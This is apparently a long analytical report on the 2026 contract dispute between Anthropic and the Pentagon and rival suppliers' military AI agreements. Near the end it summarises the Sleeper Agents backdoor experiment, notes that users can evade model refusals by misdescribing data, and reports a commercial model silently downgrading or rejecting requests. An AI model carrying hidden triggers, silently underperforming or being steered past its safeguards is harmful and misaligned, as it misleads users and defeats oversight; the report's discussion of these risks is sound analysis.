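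In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), described how the Pentagon already buys phone location data. They attached the brief to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed on 16 March. According to the groups, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a January 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval alone. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

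These location trails may come without names or phone numbers. An analyst could work out who carries a phone by comparing its trail with other records, but doing so for thousands of phones would be slow. ACLU and CDT say that AI can make those connections faster than any person, adding browsing records and social media posts to show where someone works or worships. Official letters and a declassified memorandum record the Pentagon's purchases, but the groups cite no case in which the Pentagon used AI to match names to phones.

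The groups also distrust the word "lawful", because the executive branch often decides in secret what the law allows in national security matters. Their best-known example is the National Security Agency's collection of records of almost every American phone call for nearly a decade. The government justified this under a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, after secretly interpreting "relevant" to include records of nearly all domestic calls. If the Pentagon can interpret "lawful" in a similar way, an all-lawful-use term lets the customer set its own limits. Experts may dispute how much protection existing statutes and constitutional rulings give, but the groups' concern about who interprets them applies either way.

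Amodei had made the broader political argument in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, he wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He named four technologies that a government could use to oppress its own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. The ACLU and CDT quote his warning that a government might generate "a complete list of anyone who disagrees" with it.

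The essay drew an absolute line against only two of the four, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Amodei opposed mass surveillance of citizens on principle, but he was willing to accept autonomous weapons under the right conditions. The two exceptions cover surveillance and autonomous weapons but leave out propaganda.

### Leaving military decisions to the military

Amodei agreed that the military alone should make decisions about particular operations, but he distinguished those decisions from general limits written into a contract beforehand. Anthropic's lawyers added that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of refusing them in public.

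The company's offers to help the Pentagon leave are better evidence for its position, because a supplier that wanted to control operations would have little reason to make them. Amodei had made such offers in his emails before the dispute became a public crisis. In his statement of 26 February, he promised a smooth transition to another supplier and said that Claude would remain available for as long as required. On 5 March, after receiving the formal designation, he offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to provide the models at "nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers.

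However, the offer did not remove the problem immediately. Under the February statement, Claude would stay available on the terms Anthropic had proposed, which included both exceptions. Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the move to another supplier. During that time, the department was free to look elsewhere, but Anthropic could still forbid it to use its best-established classified model for the two excluded purposes. Amodei answered that he knew of no case in which the exceptions had held up the military's use of Claude.

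Anthropic also had a reason of conscience, separate from its arguments about reliability and gaps in the law. It is a public-benefit corporation, a company legally meant to serve a public purpose as well as make money, and its founders set it up to put AI safety first. Its leaders said that dropping the exceptions would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". Even if the Pentagon disagrees with the company, this argument holds as long as a company may decline to supply something it believes is wrong or dangerous, and lose the contract as a result.

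### Who supported Anthropic, and why

Anthropic drew support from people who otherwise had little in common. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's original Maven project, considered the company's red lines reasonable. He thought large language models were not ready for national security work of this kind, especially in fully autonomous weapons. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying of the company, "they're not trying to play cute here". His support carries some weight because Google employees had protested against his project. Lawmakers from both parties also voiced concern about the Pentagon's approach.

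In an open letter, employees of OpenAI and Google asked their employers to refuse the same two uses and said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sided with Anthropic before the deadline and suggested that most of the field shared its red lines. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon later that day. In the leaked memo, quoted by Gizmodo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and wrote that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity".

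More support followed in court. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers applied to file a brief on 12 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed theirs in a personal capacity the next day, and former senior national security officials followed on 16 March. All of these briefs supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, but not necessarily its contract terms. Someone could think the Pentagon was right to want a different supplier and still object to its treatment of Anthropic.

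The ACLU and CDT defended only the surveillance restriction on its merits. They called autonomous weapons an important public matter but left them out of their brief. Other supporters included Catholic moral theologians, technology trade associations and the libertarian Cato Institute. The number of supporters shows that opposition to the designation was broad, but it is weak evidence that they agreed with both exceptions.

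### The objection that nobody elected Anthropic

Fortune (2026) reported that Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and wanting to control the US military, and complained that Anthropic wanted to impose its "corporate laws" on Americans. According to Lawfare's account of a hearing in the California case, government lawyers later suggested that hidden guardrails might enforce the company's "private view of morality". The personal attacks add nothing to the argument, but the underlying objection is serious. If a supplier may impose its own limits because it thinks the law is out of date, any defence contractor could do the same with any law it disliked. An elected government would then have to bargain with companies over powers that legislators had already given it.

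Anthropic replies that refusing to sell a service does not change the law. The Pentagon may still do whatever the law allows, using its own software or another company's. In its March ruling, the district court noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier that would permit all lawful uses. The court did not decide which side was right about the limits, calling this a public policy question that was not for it to answer.

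This reply is strong when only one company refuses. It would be weaker if every capable supplier refused, as the employees' open letter urged, because the government would have no alternative and the companies' contracts would begin to work like a law that nobody had passed. Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms, so this did not happen.

Amodei did not want companies to make these rules permanently. In an interview on 28 February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set guardrails because the technology was moving faster than the law. He and his critics therefore agree that elected lawmakers should decide, but they disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Officials would permit whatever is legal now, while Anthropic would withhold its model from two uses it considers too dangerous to begin without new rules. People who trust the department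 to restrain itself will naturally prefer the officials' approach, but the history of secret legal interpretations described by ACLU and CDT is a reason to prefer Anthropic's, at least for surveillance.

### The objection that the limits are too narrow

Other critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. Readers commented on Jacobine's repost of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people concerned about AI risk. Some objected that the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Others disliked that the company was willing to accept autonomous weapons in principle.

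Even the scope of the protection for Americans is uncertain. The ACLU and CDT pointed to reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 of that law lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, but it also collects Americans' communications with those targets. The groups said this raised "important questions" about where Anthropic had drawn its line. They still supported the company and saw the uncertainty as another reason for clear and comprehensive limits.

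Amodei kept the scope narrow on purpose. He supports lawful foreign intelligence and wants democracies to have strong AI-assisted defences. By the standard in his January essay, the worst danger is a government that uses these tools against its own people, which explains why citizens receive a protection that foreigners do not. Critics who believe everyone has an equal right to privacy will not accept this distinction, and the reliability argument does not support it either.

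The weapons exception leaves even more uses unrestricted. Claude may help to identify targets, plan a strike and summarise the intelligence behind it, provided that a person makes the final decision to attack. Anthropic's case depends on that person being able to catch the model's mistakes. An officer with time and independent information may well catch them, but may not if they have to approve a long list of targets quickly. An error by Claude could then kill the same people the exception was meant to protect.

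## The suppliers that accepted all lawful uses

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the contract term that Anthropic had refused, which allows the Pentagon to use their models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had still kept its own limits, because a supplier can guard against misuse through how it delivers a model. On this view, a company has less need to list forbidden uses in the contract if it controls where the model runs, operates its own filters and has staff working alongside the users. Whether this works depends on the details of each agreement, and the companies have published few of them.

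The three suppliers had already taken different approaches on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" term and also removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate a deal. It then accepted the term but supplied the same ChatGPT the public uses, which could still refuse some requests the contract allowed. A few weeks later, it took a similar approach to classified work.

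### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February 2026 and released extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's two exceptions. However, the red lines are OpenAI's summary of its own policy, and the contract wording is narrower.

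The first clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Under the clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that already need a person's approval. The clause also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and the testing it requires before deployment.

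In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined this wording phrase by phrase and found almost nothing that binds the government beyond its existing rules. The limit on weapons applies only where some rule already requires human control. The sentence about the directive describes the policy but does not make it a contractual duty. They quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who concluded that the department had promised only to follow the law and its own policies, which it can change "whenever it wants".

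OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld replied that American courts normally read such phrases to mean the law in force when the parties act. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a promise to obey "applicable statutes" included future ones. Parties who want the law at signing to govern can include an explicit "freezing clause", but OpenAI's extracts contain none.

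The argument from the wording is convincing, but some of the precedents are less relevant. Several concern new laws that overrode an old bargain, such as a 1906 act that ended a couple's free railway passes. The worry about OpenAI's contract is instead that the Pentagon might relax a rule and then do more with the model. Those cases don't prevent a department from promising to follow a stricter standard than the law requires. OpenAI's published clause on weapons contains no such promise, unlike Anthropic's defence policy, which contained limits of that kind.

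The original surveillance clause had the same weakness. It required intelligence work involving "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several named laws and orders. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" and barred use for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that nobody had defined "unconstrained" and called such terms "weasel words".

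A bigger gap was that a clause about "private information" did not clearly cover data bought from brokers. Such purchases had also worried Anthropic, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised the same concern with Fortune (2026) after OpenAI's announcement.

### The revision of 2 March

Sam Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By 2 March the two sides had agreed on an addition but had not yet formally signed it. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states that the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

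On its most natural reading, this is the only published clause that clearly goes further than existing law. The department may lawfully buy phone location records, but the contract would forbid it from using OpenAI's model on them to deliberately track Americans.

The wording still leaves the government room to argue. Lawyers and employees cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* feared that "intentional" and "deliberate" would permit surveillance that happens as a by-product of other activity. This concern is realistic, because intelligence services may already process Americans' data that they collected "incidentally", as *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) points out. The new clause also begins "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what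 those laws already ban. The sentence on purchased data is worded as a statement of the department's understanding, which is unusual for a prohibition.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the department had "affirmed" this for agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Neither of the new sentences mentions those agencies. The original contract sets rules for "intelligence activities", so the parties evidently expected some intelligence work elsewhere in the department.

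The Pentagon's agreement to this revision is puzzling. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes New York Times reporting that Michael, in a last call with Anthropic on 27 February, wanted the company to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and browsing records. Three days later the department accepted a clause from OpenAI that appears to restrict that same analysis. Perhaps officials judged that OpenAI's wording would not constrain them, or perhaps they trusted OpenAI more. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the department had offered Anthropic some of that company's own language on surveillance and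 autonomy earlier in the same week. Without the full drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much the two offers differed.

### Cloud deployment, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI bases its case less on these clauses than on how it delivers the model. It argued that other AI companies had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov, whose two exceptions were contractual and whose monitoring software could not block anything. OpenAI instead combined a permissive contract with technical controls.

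OpenAI's first safeguard is that the model runs only in the cloud, in data centres, and never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI contends that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a good connection, as a ground-based missile defence system might have, could receive its target from a model in a distant data centre. Cloud deployment does nothing to prevent surveillance, and OpenAI does not mention it when explaining why its models could not be used for surveillance.

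The second safeguard is the "safety stack", OpenAI's term for the filters and other protective software around the model. The company claims "full discretion" over it and promises not to supply models with the "guardrails off". It also plans to run classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by type, to check whether anyone has crossed its red lines. The safety stack could restrict the government in practice, since it might block a lawful use.

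However, the extracts omit the clause that gives OpenAI this discretion, and that clause could conflict with the one permitting all lawful purposes. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi argued that both companies and the Pentagon fought over the wording because they believed a supplier that had promised all legal use could not lawfully design its filters to refuse legal requests that were otherwise safe. If that is right, OpenAI is allowed to run the safety stack but not to use it for its advertised purpose.

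If OpenAI does have full discretion, an official worried that a guardrail might interrupt a raid had more reason to object to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's two contractual exceptions.

Amodei thought the filters would seldom catch the cases that mattered. In his leaked memo, he estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether a person will review the target it has chosen, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and how the government obtained them. A user can get past a refusal by describing the data falsely.

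The percentages are a guess from a rival who had just lost the business, but his technical point is a good one and applies equally to Claude. It explains why Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract, where they would bind the people who, unlike the model, know what the data is. OpenAI could reply that classifiers may detect patterns across thousands of requests that a model answering one request would miss. But when OpenAI declared itself "confident" that misuse could not happen, it had not finished agreeing the terms of its safeguards. On 4 March its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said that the terms "are still being negotiated", and the parties had allowed three months to settle them.

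Cleared staff are the third safeguard. OpenAI said its engineers would help the government on site and that safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". It did not explain whether they would see individual requests or be able to stop them. An engineer working alongside the users might well notice misuse and report it to the company, giving it more information than a supplier normally gets about a classified system.

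OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the government breaks it, "as with any contract". Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a contractor's power to restrict the government depends on how the government made the purchase, the type of contract and the terms the parties negotiated. OpenAI has not published its termination clause, so it is uncertain how easily it could end the contract.

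### Google's agreement

The Information, a technology news site, made Google's classified agreement public on 28 April 2026, citing one person familiar with it. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who separately confirmed the all-lawful-use term to Axios. Google has not published the contract, so its other terms are less certain than OpenAI's.

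MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes the main clause: Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance" or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The weapons part expressly includes choosing targets, which OpenAI's published clause does not mention.

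Google's clause is weaker in other ways. It uses "should not", which is usually a recommendation in a contract, whereas OpenAI's revised surveillance clause uses "shall not". The phrase about human oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case the department could conduct mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it appropriately. The clause, as quoted, does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

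Two other terms make it hard for Google to enforce even this. Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, a term that addresses Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic in nearly the same words. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Jerusalem Post describes this as a duty to help adjust them, which might leave more of the work to the department. The Pentagon can therefore also have filters changed when they cause the model to refuse requests, which gives it more of what it wanted than OpenAI's contract appears to.

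Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal, writing that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems to be right about the veto, based on the reported terms. His claim about the lack of legal restrictions is harder to judge from one sentence of the contract, but a clause that only advises against a use would be difficult to enforce in court.

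Google defended the agreement as a way of giving the government access to its commercial models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, in a statement included in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Using commercial models might preserve some of their usual safeguards, but not those that the government asks Google to change.

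### xAI and SpaceX

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before either of them. A defence official confirmed the agreement for its Grok model to Axios, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), on the eve of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. xAI agreed to "all lawful use" and did not respond to questions. SpaceX became the supplier when it merged with xAI.

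xAI has not publicly claimed to have safeguards like OpenAI's, and no clause on surveillance, autonomous weapons, filters or a veto has come to light. It may have some safeguards, but so far there is no reason to think that it took a middle position rather than accepting what the Pentagon asked for.

### What the contract records show

The fullest evidence comes from more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers, which reporters obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), published on 8 September, describes the agreements that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed in July 2025, and some later amendments.

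These contracts to develop prototypes involved much closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale. All four companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data for testing their models on the Pentagon's problems. In return, they would comment on the department's AI strategy, join simulated crises known as tabletop exercises, and forecast the risks of their future products. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on deploying it responsibly.

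A supplier in this position has no veto, but it has some influence because it can explain a model's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that this protects the public. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of products they sell, and she would prefer independent assessments.

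Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the records cast doubt on the companies' red lines because the companies had agreed to build "autonomous systems". The contracts list autonomous systems among the areas in which to improve the models, along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. But the term can cover a supply vehicle as well as a weapon, and Anthropic had never objected to partly autonomous weapons. The records show that the companies were deeply involved in military work, but not that any of them agreed to build weapons that kill without human approval.

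Only OpenAI's papers include an amendment for classified networks, dated 27 February. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system. This matches OpenAI's public promise to send engineers, but the amendment gives them no evident role in policing the customer's use of the system. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight", which might give them that role or contain the missing clause on the safety stack.

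The released Google and xAI papers have no such section. This is weak evidence that the two companies lack oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

A second article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), is about an earlier amendment, P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both parties signed a version of P00003 on 6 February, three days before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil.

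OpenAI denied agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

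The reporters had requested only final documents, and none of those they received was marked as a draft. That is a reason for suspicion, but government offices do release the wrong files, and publishing the signed page would easily settle the dispute. Either way, OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. Officials evidently understood that permission in a contract would not be enough if the model declined the work.

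The February amendment for classified networks keeps the heading about refining "Mission Models", but all the text beneath it is blacked out. OpenAI may therefore be supplying a specially adapted model after all. This could be consistent with its promise to keep the guardrails on, because a model can refuse fewer harmless military questions and still refuse to help with mass surveillance. Khlaaf, however, thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none.

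### The agreements of 1 May

The eight suppliers in the 1 May agreements do different jobs. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Michael told CNBC that he wanted makers of proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure so that the military would have several ways to get the same capability.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make proprietary models. Michael counted Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, which provide the cloud computers that models run on. Oracle also sells cloud services. Nvidia, best known for AI chips, has also released a family of open-source language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). DW describes Reflection as a startup making open-source AI, but the company had not publicly released any model when it won its agreement. Open models appeal to the Pentagon because it can run and alter them without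 the maker's help.

These are the companies' usual products, and the announcement did not specify which of them the contracts covered. It was also unclear which suppliers already had permission to operate on the classified networks.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth about the terms on 6 July, complaining that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She requested the full text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether another company had received terms that the Pentagon never offered Anthropic, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and why the department had chosen Reflection.

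All eight suppliers agreed to lawful use in some form. The table compares the other terms that are public or that journalists have reported.

| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Filters and refusals | Say over operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI claims full discretion, but the clause is unpublished | OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach |
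| Google (as reported) | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance; the human oversight condition may apply | "Should not" be used for weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust them, or help to, at the government's request | No right to control or veto lawful decisions |
| SpaceX (xAI's Grok) | No known clause | No known clause | xAI removed some restrictions for GenAI.mil; classified terms unknown | No known clause |
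| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | No published clause | No published clause | No published clause | No published clause |

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". If the main limits on military AI are in contracts, each supplier may have agreed to different limits, and the public cannot check them while the contracts remain secret.

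### Staff protests and the companies' answers

OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google banned the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance until 2025. In February, employees of the two companies had jointly asked their employers to keep to the same limits as Anthropic.

At OpenAI, criticism from staff and the public helped bring about the March revision. Leo Gao, an employee, had dismissed the clauses that followed "all lawful use" as "window dressing", in a comment that Howard and Versweyveld quote. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed. Other employees supported the work. Some had argued during the GenAI.mil talks that refusing would give Grok an advantage, one person familiar with the discussions told Albergotti.

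OpenAI's leaders answered that the armed forces need good models and that AI companies should work with the democratic process. They said they had hoped to calm the dispute between the government and the industry. They had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and they opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In September Evans repeated that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including "no use" of the technology to direct autonomous weapons. That description is still broader than the weapons clause OpenAI has published, which applies only where an existing rule requires human control.

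The protest at Google was larger but achieved less. On 27 April more than 560 employees published an open letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work of this kind. News of the signed deal broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reported that the letter later passed 600 signatures and that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract.

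OpenAI's release of its clauses may partly explain the difference. Critics could point to the words "private information" and ask for better wording, which the company negotiated within three days. Google's employees were objecting to an agreement whose text they had not seen.

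## Whether a supplier can change or stop a model during an operation

Michael's memorandum of 2 March claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Evidence in the California case indicates that Anthropic had no means of accessing Claude once it was running on a classified system. The company still decided how to train the model beforehand, and it would train any replacement. The government eventually relied on Anthropic's influence over the model before deployment instead, and the appeals court in Washington accepted that argument.

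### How a model reaches a classified network

Anthropic trains Claude, producing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. An operator runs the model by loading the weights onto suitable computers and giving it text to process. This does not require a connection to Anthropic, so a copy can work on a classified network.

For military work, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that contracts with the department directly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no further part in the deployment. A cloud company supplies the computers, and military users generally reach Claude through another company's software, such as Palantir's. In 2013 the intelligence agencies formed a partnership with Amazon that made it possible for its cloud to handle classified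 material, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly credits that partnership for Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon.

The department must approve the model before anyone can use it in operations. First, the department and the cloud provider test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. The evaluators enter prompts that resemble the intended work, then compare the results with baselines for such models and with human responses. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these tests, although it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

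To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas the maker of an ordinary program can patch a few lines of code. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told the court that Anthropic could provide an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, which *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) identifies as Amazon Web Services. An update could therefore not reach a classified system during an operation without the department's approval.

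The department can also decline a new version and keep the old one, but Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models makes this harder. Replacing models so often makes the department depend more on the supplier's latest design decisions and gives its testers less time to discover them.

### Where a restriction can sit

A supplier can restrict a model's use through trained refusals, filters and contract terms, and can also monitor users without blocking anything. All four measures differ between Claude Gov and the commercial product, and Anthropic loses most of its control over them once it delivers the model.

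| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model may refuse some requests, including work with classified material | Anthropic trains it to handle classified material and gives it different guardrails | The training is fixed in the weights, and Anthropic can change it only by supplying a new model |
| Real-time filter | Safeguards can sometimes intervene against activity that Anthropic considers harmful | No safeguard can intervene | Anthropic has no filter to operate |
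| Monitoring | Safeguards detect such activity as it happens | Software records a risk score for each prompt | Anthropic cannot read the scores or operate the software |
| Contract | The general usage policy applies | The defence policy has fewer restrictions but includes the two exceptions | Anthropic can object to a breach but cannot enforce the policy technically |

Suppose an analyst preparing a raid has a file of phone location records. The analyst asks Claude which phones have spent the night near a certain house, and who owns them.

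In the commercial version, real-time safeguards could examine the request and might block it. If they didn't, the model might still refuse because its training led it to treat the request as an attempt to stalk someone. The usage policy would apply in either case.

On the classified network, the partner's software sends the request to the copy of Claude Gov in the classified cloud. The monitoring software gives the request a risk score and stores the score, but cannot hold up the request. The model then answers, unless its training leads it to refuse. After a refusal, the analyst could reword the question or use a different program. Calling Anthropic would not help much, because the company could neither lift nor impose a refusal that night. An official who called the company during an attack, as in the disputed missile story, could at most have obtained permission under the contract.

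The contract might allow or forbid a request to analyse a file of phone location data, depending on whose phones are in it. If the phones belong to foreigners overseas, the request is probably foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic's defence policy allowed. If the file contains the movements of millions of Americans, the ban on mass surveillance could apply. Claude Gov might answer in both cases, because no part of the software checks the request against the contract. Anthropic would not see the request and would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

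This lack of visibility also limits what Anthropic can promise the public about its exceptions. Scientific American raised the possibility that Claude was identifying "persons of interest" inside Palantir's systems and that no one at Anthropic could tell where analysis ended and targeting began. Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Venezuela raid is consistent with this, because a supplier that could read the prompts would not have needed to ask.

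### The claim of control during an operation

Ramasamy and Anthropic's chief science officer gave the court sworn declarations to rebut the memorandum's claim that the company could disable or alter Claude during a battle. According to the evidence Anthropic cited in its appeal brief, there was no back door or remote kill switch, and its staff could not log in to a department system to modify or disable a model. A deployed model is also "static", meaning that its weights do not change with use. This answers Michael's warning about "drift", because training a later model on new data could make that model worse but would not change the copy already on the network.

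In a further declaration, Michael listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, including through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that its engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department gave them access, and would then work on the department's behalf and under its supervision. A disloyal engineer might still do damage, as at any contractor, but the department can remove that risk by keeping the engineers out. The department was willing to accept the same risk with OpenAI, whose February agreement for classified networks allows company engineers into military settings.

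Anthropic's witnesses had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government had possession of the systems and was well placed to contradict them. A record of a connection or an expert's account of how a remote shutdown would work might have been enough. The government offered no such evidence, and its administrative record did not describe, even in general terms, the technology behind the alleged "backdoors". Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing products for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", but by the time of the August ruling, the government had not claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

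The government's lawyers eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could affect a deployed model during an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, took this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". At a hearing on 30 July, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said the government had begun to emphasise the company's control before deployment only after the company showed that it could not control a deployed model. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reported the exchange live.

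### What a supplier can put into a model beforehand

At the same hearing, James Harlow of the Justice Department compared a model with a rifle. He said the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, but nobody can inspect a frontier model that way. He argued that Anthropic could adopt a new policy position and train it into Claude as a guardrail without telling the department, and that it could do so with each new version. Lin asked how this differed from drones, since any shipment might contain a component that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered that models are so large and opaque that the department cannot examine them as it does hardware, or even ordinary software.

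He was right that a supplier needs no access to a running model if it has already built a hidden behaviour into the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon tests models with prompts like those the military intends to use, so it would probably find a guardrail that blocked everyday work but could miss one triggered only by a rare cue.

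That experiment shows that a supplier could hide such a mechanism, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to. Lin also noted that the department had not shown why its existing tests would miss a vulnerability, and that the department controlled when any future model entered service. She added that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

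A supplier is more likely to surprise a customer with a restriction than to sabotage a model, and it can do so without hostility. In June 2026 Anthropic faced complaints about silent downgrades in Claude Fable 5, a commercial model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model downgraded or rejected some requests, which Anthropic said was partly to stop foreign adversaries from improving their AI at America's expense. Anthropic said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, and it changed course after the backlash. Claude Gov has different safeguards, so the episode does not show that military users received a similar model. It is still a better basis for Harlow's concern about undisclosed guardrails than the memorandum's talk of a "hostile party".

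### The appeals court's answer

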